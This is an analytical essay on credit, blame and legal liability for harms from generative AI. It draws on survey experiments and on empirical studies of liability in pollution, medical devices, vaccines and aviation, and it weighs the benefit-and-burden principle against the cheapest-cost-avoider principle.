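Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, whereas people can deserve blame for unintended harm just by being reckless or negligent. Generative AI takes over much of the effort, but people who publish its text still have a duty to read it properly. They conclude that using generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" and leaves the standards for blame unchanged.

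Strictly speaking, the standard for credit hasn't changed either. It has always depended on effort and skill, and a person who types a short prompt contributes less of both. A user can therefore earn some of the credit back. If the analyst in the consulting example spent two days tracing every claim to its source, she would deserve some credit when the report won the contract. If a convincing fabrication still got through, she would have a good answer to the charge of carelessness. In theory, care should improve her standing whether the report succeeds or fails.

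*What Makes Creation Human?* takes a related view, that an author must be able to defend a work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. An analyst who had traced the sources could do all of this, while one who had only skimmed the report would struggle to defend it.

### An experiment in four countries

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how the public assigns credit and blame. They registered their two main predictions in advance and surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore between July and September 2023.

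Each participant read one of six versions of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin produced the post with a standard language model, with a personalised model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, or by hand using information from the internet. The post contains either useful information that helps many people or disinformation that harms many people. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it).

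The table gives the differences in average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Participants | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
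| United States | 463 | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | 603 | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | 288 | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

Robin lost credit for using a standard model in all three countries with usable data. Personalisation restored most of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States, but less than half of it in China. In these three countries, credit with a personalised model was 4 to 7 points below credit for writing by hand, and none of these differences was significant. Earp and colleagues discarded the answers of the writing-by-hand group in Singapore because a programming error had shown that group information about language models.

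Some participants explained that the personalised model had drawn on Robin's own ideas and past work. Earp and colleagues suggest that users of such models may also find it easier to claim authorship and intellectual property rights.

Blame depended much less on the tool. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," one American participant wrote. But British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model than for writing by hand, which the researchers had not expected. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model than the standard one, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Earp and colleagues speculate that people may suspect a personalised model of repeating errors or biases in its user's earlier work.

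Robin received more blame for harm than credit for benefit in every country. This gap by itself is weak evidence about AI, because it also appeared when Robin wrote the post by hand, and a point of credit may not equal a point of blame. Looking at credit and blame separately gives better evidence. In the United States, using a standard model reduced Robin's credit by about 25 points but did not reduce the blame.

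Robin skims the post in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether careful checking would have reduced the blame or restored the credit, a limitation that matters for safety. The researchers also excluded nearly three in ten of the British and American participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

Attitudes may have changed since 2023, when the survey described ChatGPT as "a new technology". Nguyen and colleagues cite a figure that almost half of American adults had used an AI chatbot by June 2026. The more recent experiments by Nguyen's team and by Carro and Lagnado measured responsibility for harm but not credit for success, so they cover only half of the asymmetry. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that users may receive less blame when an agent chooses harmful means on its own. That excuse is weaker for Robin, who read the post, if only quickly, and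 chose to publish it.

### What users may do about it

Earp and colleagues measured judgments rather than behaviour, but they suggest that the asymmetry could discourage people from using generative AI or admitting they use it. The asymmetry's effect on checking is harder to predict, and what follows is inference.

Suppose an American analyst would get 70 points of credit for a good report she wrote by hand and 80 points of blame for a harmful one. A check that turns a harmful report into a good one is then worth 150 points to her. If she used a standard model, her credit would fall to about 45 points but her blame would stay at 80, so the same check would be worth about 125. This loss of credit would give her slightly less reason to check, because a good report would do less for her reputation.

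She might still check more for other reasons. The model's drafts may contain more errors than her own, so each hour of checking would prevent more harm. Her colleagues may also see the checking as real work and credit her for it. An employer could encourage this by asking her to record which sources she opened and what she corrected.

The asymmetry gives her a clearer reason to use AI less. If 95 percent of her reports turn out well with or without the model, she loses about 24 points of credit per report on average by using it. The extra blame that British participants gave would add only about half a point to that loss, because harmful reports are rare. She may still use the model if it saves her three days of work.

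She could also use it and tell nobody, which would save time and let her keep the credit. This is probably the worst response for safety. An editor who believes a person wrote the report may look for weak arguments and typing errors, and not think to check whether the cited books exist. And if nobody knows an error came from a model, nobody reports it to the developer.

None of this gives developers much reason to improve their testing. If people give less credit for all AI-assisted work, demand falls for careful and careless developers alike. A developer could respond by selling personalised models, which restore the user's credit but don't necessarily reduce errors. Blame would encourage testing if users who feared it could tell which models were more accurate and would pay more for them.

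### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the people who designed or bought the system.

Suppose the consulting firm gives one analyst 40 AI-written reports to check each day, which leaves her 12 minutes for each. She can catch 20 percent of false accusations in that time, but could catch 80 percent with an hour per report. A false accusation gets through, and the firm dismisses her. Her replacement, afraid of being dismissed too, might concentrate harder and catch 25 percent. Only the manager who sets the workload can give analysts an hour per report, and he has little reason to if they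 take the blame.

The evidence that people blame the nearest human is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, and people blamed the automated driver less. In another experiment they cite, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The human's role probably matters. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave fairly little blame to a user who had made an innocent request, but a safety driver or a checker is easier to blame because she has accepted a duty to prevent the harm.

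Blame can also shift when the law rules out blaming the machine, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors. Among the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system, the user's share rose noticeably in 48 and the victim's in 40, including 17 in which both did. This was partly arithmetic, since the AI system's share had to go to someone else. The people who gained blame weren't always innocent. In one case, the victim had ignored two emails advising him to back up his files.

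Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability to harms from generative AI. This rule lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant who was at fault. Suppose a jury assigns 30 percent of the fault for a $100,000 loss to a careless company and 70 percent to a user with no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $30,000. Under the proposed rule, the company pays the full $100,000, so its liability share rises from 0.3 to 1 even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the user. The rule would have no effect if the jury cleared the company completely, and it would not restore any compensation the victim lost by being assigned some of the machine's fault.

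### Engineers inside a liable company

A company can have a strong incentive to be careful while its employees have little. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $200,000 and lower the chance of a $100 million accident by half a percentage point. If the developer is liable for the full harm, the testing saves it $500,000 in expected damages and is worth doing. But the manager in charge gets a $40,000 bonus for releasing on time. The company would pay any damages, perhaps years after he has left, so he releases the model without the extra testing.

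The company can correct this itself, for example by holding back part of the bonus until the model has run safely for two years. Damages can therefore influence staff through pay and promotion, even if no one deserves punishment. This works only if senior managers can find out who skipped the tests and are not themselves hurrying to meet the deadline.

Choi thinks most approaches to AI safety focus too little on the engineers who build the systems. Rules about computing power, product defects or strict liability concern the technology, and in his view they allow engineers to "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". In a negligence case, the court examines what the engineers did. They might have to explain under oath why they left out a test, which is unpleasant even if their employer pays the damages.

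Choi describes two ways in which negligence law could treat AI developers. If they remain ordinary employees, the employer shares liability for their carelessness and has a strong reason to insure and defend them. The employer might also try to avoid that liability by giving risky work, such as cleaning training data, to outside contractors. If the law instead treats developers as professionals, like doctors, each developer would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when Choi wrote.

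Personal liability for damages would do little to change the manager's decision. If he had $400,000 in savings, the extra month of testing would reduce his own expected loss by only $2,000, far less than the bonus. He is judgment-proof, like a small company facing a very large accident. Insurance would pay the victims, but it would make him more careful only if the premium depended on how he worked.

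A penalty for skipping the test could be more effective than a penalty for the accident. If losing a professional licence would cost the manager $1.5 million in future earnings, and inspectors had a one in ten chance of catching him, skipping the test would cost him $150,000 on average. Negligence law can't penalise the skipped test on its own, because it requires an injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket but is not liable for negligence. Choi doubts that a profession must have licences, although he accepts that they effectively keep out unqualified people.

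Personal penalties could also create new crumple zones. If the law punished whoever signed the safety report, a company could give that job to a junior engineer with no power to delay the release. Experienced engineers might refuse the role, or avoid putting their worries in writing.

Penalties for senior managers are more likely to reach the people who set budgets and release dates. Danaher discusses a version of this idea borrowed from the military, where commanders can be held responsible for what their troops do. If managers knew in advance that they would be held responsible for what their robots do, they might delay a dangerous release or insist on a way to switch the system off. The warning would also make it fairer to punish them.

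Danaher worries mainly that such a rule could punish managers who had done nothing wrong. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed after the Second World War for crimes by troops he had reportedly lost contact with. Requiring proof that a manager had ignored a known danger or refused to pay for reasonable tests would avoid much of this unfairness, and the Hawley–Murphy bill's conditions for criminal liability are closer to that standard. But this requirement would leave the retribution gap open after an accident at a careful company, where victims could still receive compensation though nobody would deserve prison.

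## Evidence from medicine and other industries

The argument about liability and care has so far rested mostly on models and hypothetical figures. Economists have tested parts of it in industries such as chemicals, medical devices, vaccines and small aircraft, where the law changed abruptly for some companies but not others.

Studies of liability in medicine and other industries measure different outcomes. Liability may change how much companies invent, how much of that work aims at safety, and how many people their products injure. For example, a chatbot developer afraid of lawsuits might launch two products a year instead of four and put half its engineers on safety instead of a tenth. Counting only its patents would not show how many people its products injured.

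### Parent companies and pollution

The closest test of reward without liability comes from industrial pollution. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court gave parent companies stronger protection against having to pay their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. A parent could still collect a subsidiary's profits, so its *r* stayed the same while its *s* fell. Federal appeals courts had previously disagreed on this, so the ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others.

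Akey and Appel used this split as their comparison in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parent companies had gained protection. The subsidiaries took less care by investing less in pollution control, but Akey and Appel found no evidence that they produced more. Sussman's commentary on the paper, *Discussion* (2019), puts the fall in production-related pollution control at 15 to 17 percent.

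According to Akey and Appel's slides, the increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's judgment-proof model predicts. If the subsidiary can't pay and the parent doesn't have to, neither saves money by fitting a filter. The study's main weakness here is that it measured emissions, not illness. A factory manager also knows fairly well which equipment reduces pollution, whereas an AI developer often has to find out what would make its model safer.

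### Research spending and damages caps

The usual complaint about liability is that it stops companies from inventing. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a small model to show why this need not be true. A company chooses *x*, its chance of successfully developing a new technology, and a higher chance costs more. Its best choice is

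*x* = (*b*′ − *b*) + (*q* − *q*′)*H*.

Here *b* is the expected profit from the old technology, *q* is its chance of injuring someone, and *b*′ and *q*′ are the same quantities for the new one. *H* is what an injury costs the company in liability. Suppose the new technology adds 0.2 to profit and the old one has a 30 percent chance of injuring someone. If the new technology lowers that chance to 10 percent, doubling *H* from 0.5 to 1 raises *x* from 30 to 40 percent. If the new technology instead raises the chance to 40 percent, the same doubling lowers *x* from 15 to 10 percent. More liability encourages safer inventions and discourages riskier ones, so total innovation could rise or fall.

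Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found both effects among large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. The study compares companies with higher and lower liability costs, with no change in the law, so it concerns differences in *s*. At the average level of those costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, for example from 2 percent of sales to 2.3 percent. At very high levels, liability reduced research spending. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, which suggests that some of the money went into safer designs.

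Cause and effect are hard to separate because a company that does a lot of research sells more new products, which may attract more lawsuits. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales. He stresses the harm when those costs are very high, while Galasso and Luo treat the same results as evidence against Porter. Both readings fit the figures, and which one matters for AI depends on how large developers' liability costs become.

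Galasso and Luo (2018), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied the caps that some states placed between 1985 and 2005 on the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. They compared medical-instrument patents by inventors in states with and without caps, and found about 14 percent fewer patents where there was a cap. The fall was much larger in specialties with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change.

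The caps lowered *s* for doctors, not for the companies that make devices, so the effect probably reached those companies through sales. Suppose a surgeon expects a monitor to save her $2,000 a year in damages. If a cap halves the awards, she will pay at most $1,000 a year for it, and a company that has to charge $1,500 a year loses the sale and, with it, the reward for making surgery safer. By the same mechanism, a liable consulting firm would pay a developer more for a model that seldom invents accusations, and the study is some evidence that this mechanism works.

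But Galasso and Luo inferred the demand for safer devices from the pattern across specialties and did not measure patient outcomes. They also attribute a sizeable part of the fall to practising doctors who invent devices. Lawyers who use chatbots seldom build them, so AI developers might respond less.

### Implants and their suppliers

Liability lawsuits can also be expensive for a company that earns almost nothing from the product. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials and earned a few thousand dollars in revenue from the implants. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

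In response, other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because those had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. For example, if both groups had started at 100 patents a year and the other devices had risen to 125, implants would have fallen to 80, which is 36 percent below 125.

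The shortage of materials explains the fall in American companies' implant patents better than a fall in demand does. Demand might have fallen anyway, because patients had read about the failures, but the patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which faced similar demand and could buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own research on polymers did not suffer, since implants were a trivial part of its business.

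The lawsuits raised the suppliers' perceived *s* while their *r* stayed tiny, and the device makers lost much of their expected reward as a result. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not subtract the harm that some of those devices would have done, so the figure doesn't show that the liability was a mistake overall.

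They expect the same could happen in AI, where large companies supply general-purpose systems to many small ones that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. A developer that earns $5,000 a year from a medical start-up and fears a $40 million lawsuit may well refuse to serve it. However, the case for an exemption is weaker in AI. DuPont sold an ordinary material and told device makers that testing the implants was their job. A model developer can often make the start-up's product safer by retraining the model, and an exemption would take away one of its reasons to do so.

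### Lawsuits over medical devices

In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 through large groups of lawsuits that the federal courts had combined. They compared the affected product categories and companies with those not facing such suits. In a year without active litigation, a company in an affected category had a 37 percent chance of applying to market a new product in that category. During the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, this chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent.

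Other companies selling the same kind of device also slowed down, by about half as much. The defendants did not slow down on their other products, and new applications recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended. The companies did not patent less during the lawsuits. They kept doing research but delayed selling the results.

One likely reason for the delay is that a plaintiff's lawyer may present a redesigned product as evidence that the old one was defective. A rule meant to encourage safer products can therefore keep them off the market for years. An AI developer facing a suit over its chatbot's advice might similarly hesitate to release a version that gives better advice, although software is much easier to update than a hip joint.

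The research that continued focused more on safety. Galasso and Luo searched patent titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "error" and "failure", and found that the share of patents containing them rose during litigation and then returned to its earlier level. New devices were also linked to fewer reported deaths and injuries, both in number and as a share of all reported problems. But nobody knew how many patients had used each device. If doctors used the new devices less, or only on healthier patients, reports would fall even if the devices were no safer.

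Companies with bad products may get sued for them and may also be slow to replace them for other reasons. Galasso and Luo dealt with this problem partly by using differences in how device malfunctions were reported. Between 1999 and 2019, the American Food and Drug Administration let makers of about 100 kinds of device report many malfunctions to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Published reports predicted lawsuits but unpublished ones did not, so two companies with equally troublesome devices could face very different risks of being sued. Comparisons based on this difference confirmed that litigation slowed new products.

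Publication raised the makers' share *s* without any change in liability law. A public register of AI incidents would presumably raise developers' share too. But it would also give them a reason to report less, which is a serious problem when the regulator depends on them for its information.

### A fund for vaccine injuries

In 1986 Congress reduced vaccine makers' liability and set up a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines against polio; diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough; and measles, mumps and rubella. The government paid successful claims without requiring proof of fault, usually at less than a court would have awarded, and financed the payments through a tax on the vaccines. This lowered the makers' *s*, though they still bore part of the cost through the tax.

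Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* studied the fund together with two policies that raised the reward by enlarging the market. In 1991 the government recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. Together, the three policies led to about 1.2 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease, relative to vaccines that none of the policies affected. The earlier average was 0.5, so Finkelstein calls this a 2.5-fold increase.

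Two of the three policies changed *r* and not *s*, so that figure doesn't estimate the effect of reduced liability. Her data allow a rough comparison for the fund alone. Between 1983–86 and 1996–99, trials of the four groups of vaccines the fund covered rose from about 0.4 to 1.5 a year per group, while trials for 26 diseases outside all three policies rose from 0.09 to 0.6 a year per disease. The increase was therefore about 0.6 trials a year larger for the fund's vaccines. Nearly all of the increase for the fund's vaccines came from whooping cough and diphtheria–tetanus, and some of it may be double counting, since a trial of a combined vaccine counts once for each disease.

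More trials did not necessarily mean better vaccines. Finkelstein thinks most of the research that the fund encouraged was probably wasteful, because very good vaccines already existed for three of the four groups and a new maker would mainly take sales from an existing one. The waste was small compared with the benefits of vaccination, and the fund's purpose was to keep existing vaccines available. Finkelstein does credit the larger reward for flu vaccines with producing a better one, a nasal vaccine approved in 2003 that protected 85 percent of healthy adults, compared with 58 percent for the best older vaccines.

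The study did not measure injuries, so it can't show whether vaccine makers became less careful once the fund protected them. A tax on sales gives a maker no reason to test more thoroughly unless safer vaccines are taxed less. A similar fund for AI could pay people harmed by a chatbot and keep useful systems on the market, but regulators or a risk-based tax would have to give developers a reason to be careful.

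### Accidents and deaths

Few studies count accidents directly, and the clearest of these concerns small aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small planes once the planes were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes that had passed this age with similar planes that had not. Manufacturers could no longer change the design of planes already built, so any difference in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

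Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) estimates that accidents became about 13.6 percent less likely when an aircraft's manufacturer stopped being liable. Owners flew these planes less often, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. With the manufacturers' *s* at zero, owners could no longer sue and bore more of the loss themselves.

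This supports the prediction that users check less when someone else will pay. It doesn't show that ending a manufacturer's liability is safe, because the study deliberately held the manufacturer's care constant. A company designing a new plane after 1994 knew its liability would end after 18 years, and might have spent less on parts that wear out after 20 years. Pilots can also protect themselves, unlike the competitor in the consulting example, which didn't see the report before the report caused harm.

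Studies that compare whole states give much less certain results. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000 with states that did not. They linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road deaths, with the largest reduction from product liability reform. They suggested that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that potential victims took more care.

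When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state to have its own trend in deaths, the effect of product liability reform disappeared. The reforming states may already have been getting safer. Of the reforms they had linked to fewer deaths, only caps on damages for pain and suffering kept even a weak effect, of about 2 percent. Viscusi cites the study as showing that lower liability costs "enhance safety", which seems too strong. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), Rubin and Shepherd found the opposite on the roads, linking the reforms to about 7,500 more deaths.

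Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability to harm from generative AI. Many states have limited this rule, and *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental deaths fell afterwards. Perhaps people became more careful when they could no longer leave a richer defendant to pay the damages. Rubin and Shepherd found no clear effect from the same reform, so the fall in deaths is a reason for caution about the proposal more than a case against it.

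| Change | Share it moved | Amount of innovation | Effort aimed at safety | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for parent companies (Akey and Appel) | Parents' *s* fell | No data | Pollution control fell | Emissions rose 5–9%; no data on injuries |
| Caps on malpractice damages (Galasso and Luo) | Doctors' *s* fell, and with it device makers' *r* | Patents fell 14% | Probably fell | No data |
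| Lawsuits against material suppliers (Galasso and Luo) | Suppliers' *s* rose; device makers' *r* fell | Implant patents fell 36% | No data | No data |
| Lawsuits against device makers (Galasso and Luo) | Makers' *s* rose | New products fell 40%; patents did not fall | Share of safety patents rose | Fewer severe reports, but no data on use |
| Vaccine injury fund (Finkelstein) | Makers' *s* fell | More clinical trials | No data | No data |
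| Wider market for hepatitis B and flu vaccines (Finkelstein) | Makers' *r* rose | More clinical trials | No data | No data |
| End of liability for old aircraft (Helland and Tabarrok) | Makers' *s* fell; owners bore more | No data | Pilots took more care | Accidents fell 13.6% |
| State limits on liability (Rubin and Shepherd) | Defendants' *s* mostly fell | No data | No data | Fewer deaths, but not robustly |

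### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measures how an AI developer's spending on safety responds to liability. Galasso and Luo wrote *Punishing Robots* with self-driving cars and surgical robots in mind, but it also argues from other industries. They suggest keeping users liable while machines still need supervision, and expect more liability to shift to producers as machines become autonomous and users have less opportunity to prevent accidents. The aircraft study supports their argument about users. The pollution study gives reason to worry about producers that escape liability in the meantime.

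Galasso and Luo also connect safety to intellectual property, since easy copying can discourage safer designs, as it does other inventions. An exception is when customers can't tell safe products from dangerous ones and one company's accident scares them away from every company's products. A large developer might then give its safety methods to rivals to protect its own sales.

Direct evidence on AI developers would have to show that a lawsuit caused a safeguard, not just that it preceded one. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company in March and the company introduces age checks in June. Its engineers may have started work on them in January, or the company may have been responding to newspaper stories, a new law or a rival's product. OpenAI told the eight attorneys general that it had built protections for young users, but its reply doesn't make clear whether earlier lawsuits were the reason.

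Products can also become safer for reasons unrelated to the courts. Viscusi notes that American road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, and that surges in liability costs had no apparent link to accident trends. If a model's error rate halves in the year after a lawsuit, researchers need to compare that drop with the change in error rates for models whose developers were not sued.

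Researchers might be able to measure how liability affects AI developers' safety testing by comparing kinds of harm. Comparing American states would probably not work well, because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover injuries to people but not a company's lost business. If developers' tests for dangerous medical advice then began improving faster than their tests for false accusations against companies, liability would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to rule out pressure from customers and regulators, who may also care more about medical advice, and developers would have to disclose what they spend on each kind of test.

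## The argument that whoever gains should also pay

The studies of factories, implants and aircraft measured what happened when liability moved from one party to another, but they can't tell us who ought to bear it. A popular answer is that whoever profits from an AI system should pay for the harm it does. This is the benefit-and-burden principle, and as an argument about safety it runs roughly as follows:

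1. The party that takes the benefit of an AI output usually controls its risk.
2. A party that controls a risk takes more care if it has to pay for the harm.
3. Nobody else could prevent the harm more easily.
4. So the party that takes the benefit should pay for the harm.

The accident model and the pollution study both support the claim that paying for harm makes people more careful. The claims about control and about nobody else being better placed are weaker because they depend on who built the system, who used it and what either could have done.

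### Fairness without prevention

People also defend the principle as fair, arguing that a company that profits from its product shouldn't leave strangers with the losses when it fails. Lee argues similarly that patent holders who collect money from unforeseen uses of their inventions should bear some responsibility for those uses.

The fairness argument applies even when making the developer pay prevents no future harm. Suppose a developer earns $1 million from a model that costs a stranger $200,000 through a fault that no known test would have found. Making the developer pay won't improve its testing, though the developer might think harder before releasing its next model. It still seems fairer to take the $200,000 from the developer's profit than from the stranger. Someone who cares only about incentives would have no reason to move the loss unless doing so would change the developer's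 decisions.

Taken literally, the fairness version has odd results. In the consulting example, the developer received 5 percent of the benefit, the consulting firm 55 percent, and the department that read the report for free 40 percent. If each paid that share of the competitor's $300,000 loss, the department would owe $120,000 for reading a report that saved it $40,000. A defender of the principle could reply that only parties who set out to produce the report for gain should pay. The developer would then owe $25,000 and the firm $275,000. This split is more sensible, but it prevents false accusations only if the firm can do something about them.

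### Control as the basis of authorship and liability

Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, tries to connect benefit and liability through control. An author decides what goes into a work and who may copy it, and in her view this control also gives the author a duty to keep the work from doing harm. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals already follow, says that authorship implies responsibility and does not accept AI systems as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy.

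A company can take that responsibility. Cohen Ganot therefore proposes that when an AI system has contributed substantially to a paper, the journal might name the system's developer as a co-author, who would be liable for misconduct in the research. The developer couldn't use a contract to keep authorship while disclaiming liability, because courts would examine such agreements and cancel them if necessary. She expects AI companies to fund more research if they can share in the results, and thinks scientists would no longer have to answer for predictions from a model they don't control.

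Cohen Ganot's main example is a search for antibiotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers trained a model on about 39,000 compounds, each labelled by how well it worked against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium that kills more than 10,000 Americans a year. They used the model to screen 12 million compounds and tested the most promising in the laboratory. Their paper doesn't list an AI company as an author. Cohen Ganot thinks this was a mistake, because the researchers would be liable for errors in a model they didn't fully control.

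The example doesn't fit her argument well. By her description, the researchers trained the model, investigated how it made its predictions and used three other models to check them. They seem to have been both developer and user, so a test based on control would leave authorship and liability where they are now. Her proposal makes more sense for a laboratory that rents a finished model, can't inspect it, and publishes a prediction of a kind the developer knew was unreliable.

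Even then, a developer could avoid the liability by declining to be an author. It would lose little by doing so, since it earns its money from fees. Cohen Ganot acknowledges that AI providers have so far chosen not to claim copyright in outputs, though she thinks this may change as outputs become more valuable. Until it does, a rule that ties liability to authorship would not account for most of the developer's reward. She also limits her claims to scientific research, where someone must be named as a paper's author.

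In *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrial Causation in AI-Generated Outputs*, Alhadeff makes a similar argument about copyright infringement. If the law treats the user as the author of a picture, the AI company shouldn't be liable when the picture infringes someone's copyright, and if the company is the author, the user shouldn't be liable. Alhadeff compares separating authorship from liability to giving a painter the rights to a painting but making the paintbrush manufacturer pay when the painter copies Mickey Mouse. The painter would have no incentive to stop copying.

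This argument works for a user who asks for a picture of Mickey Mouse. Alhadeff also considers a user who asks for "a cartoon mouse" and gets Mickey anyway, and concedes that blaming this user feels unfair. With a less famous character, the user might not notice the copying. A paintbrush maker can't prevent its brushes from being used to paint Mickey Mouse, but a developer can filter its model's pictures, so the developer may be the better party to hold liable even if the user owns the result.

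### When nobody can separate the contributions

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can trace control at all. After a person and an AI agent have revised a document together for many rounds, it may be impossible to tell which of them introduced a given idea or mistake. In one of their examples, a company's AI agent screens job applicants and develops a discriminatory pattern, which might come from the training data, the company's settings or the agent's later adaptation. The company benefits from the agent's work but may escape liability because nobody can identify the cause. Mukherjee and Chang call this an "enterprise responsibility gap".

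The gap may be narrower than they suggest, at least in hiring. As they note, American discrimination law holds employers liable for screening tools with discriminatory effects, even if another company built the tool. A rejected applicant doesn't have to show where in the software the bias came from.

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to stop trying to separate the contributions. Copyright would normally go to the person who directed the work, or to the organisation that commissioned it, as long as they kept records and a human approved the result. The inventor would be the person who directed the AI-assisted research, verified the result and put it into practice, even if the crucial idea came from the machine. For harm in dangerous fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and broader liability for the organisations that deploy AI, reduced for those that followed good safety practices.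 For common, less serious harms, they suggest no-fault funds like the American one for vaccine injuries.

Reward and liability would often go to different parties under this scheme. Suppose a freelance engineer uses an AI agent to design a bracket for a playground swing, and the bracket breaks and injures a child. The engineer would own the design and keep the income from it, while the agent's developer might be strictly liable for the injury. If a manufacturer used the agent for its own products, it would own the design and probably share the liability.

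Mukherjee and Chang reject a new property right in AI outputs partly because it would break "the essential link between rights and responsibility", but their own proposal breaks that link for the freelance engineer. Separating ownership from liability still seems reasonable here, because they want liability to fall on the party best placed to manage the risk in advance, and that party may not be the owner.

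A court can often identify that party without knowing who contributed what. Perhaps no one can establish whether the false accusation in the consulting report came from the analyst's prompt or the model's training. The court could still find out what it would have cost the analyst to check the claim and the developer to make such fabrications rarer.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

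The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Mukherjee and Chang cite. Under his rule, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost (the "cheapest cost avoider") is liable, regardless of who gains from the activity.

Suppose, as before, that a model invents one accusation in every 10,000 reports and customers write a million reports a year. If each accusation costs its victim $300,000, the total harm is $30 million a year. The developer could halve the error rate for $5 million a year, which would prevent $15 million of harm. Customers could instead pay $60 to have each report checked, which would catch 80 percent of the accusations. That would prevent $24 million of harm but cost $60 million. The developer is the cheapest avoider, and the checks aren't worth doing.

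Yet the consulting firm gained eleven times as much from its report as the developer did. If the law makes the party that gained more pay, the firm pays for a defect that only the developer can fix at a reasonable cost. The developer then has no reason to spend the $5 million unless customers can see the error rate and will pay more for a better model.

The answer changes if an analyst could catch the same 80 percent of accusations with a two-minute search that costs $2. Customers could then prevent $24 million of harm for $2 million, and retraining the model would prevent only $3 million more, too little to justify its cost. The consulting firm would be both the cheapest avoider and the party that gains most, so it would be liable under both principles.

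The benefit-and-burden principle is more convincing for decisions about how much to use a system. Even after the developer halves the error rate, each report carries $15 of expected harm, so nobody should write one worth only $10. The user decides whether to write it. A liable developer that charges by the report would add $15 to its price, and the user would skip a report worth $10. But the consulting firm pays a flat $5,000 a year, so an extra report adds nothing to its bill, and only liability of its own would discourage the firm from writing it.

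### A model that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, separate gain from control more sharply. Suppose a research laboratory gives away a model that brings its users $50 million of benefit and helps fraudsters do $5 million of harm. The laboratory could have reduced the harm to $3 million by spending $200,000 to remove dangerous material from the training data. It could have done this only before publication, because it can't recall the copies.

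The laboratory earns nothing, so under the benefit-and-burden principle it would owe nothing and would have no financial reason to clean up the data. The European exemption for non-commercial free software has the same effect. The fraudsters profit from the harm and should pay for it, but their victims will rarely find them.

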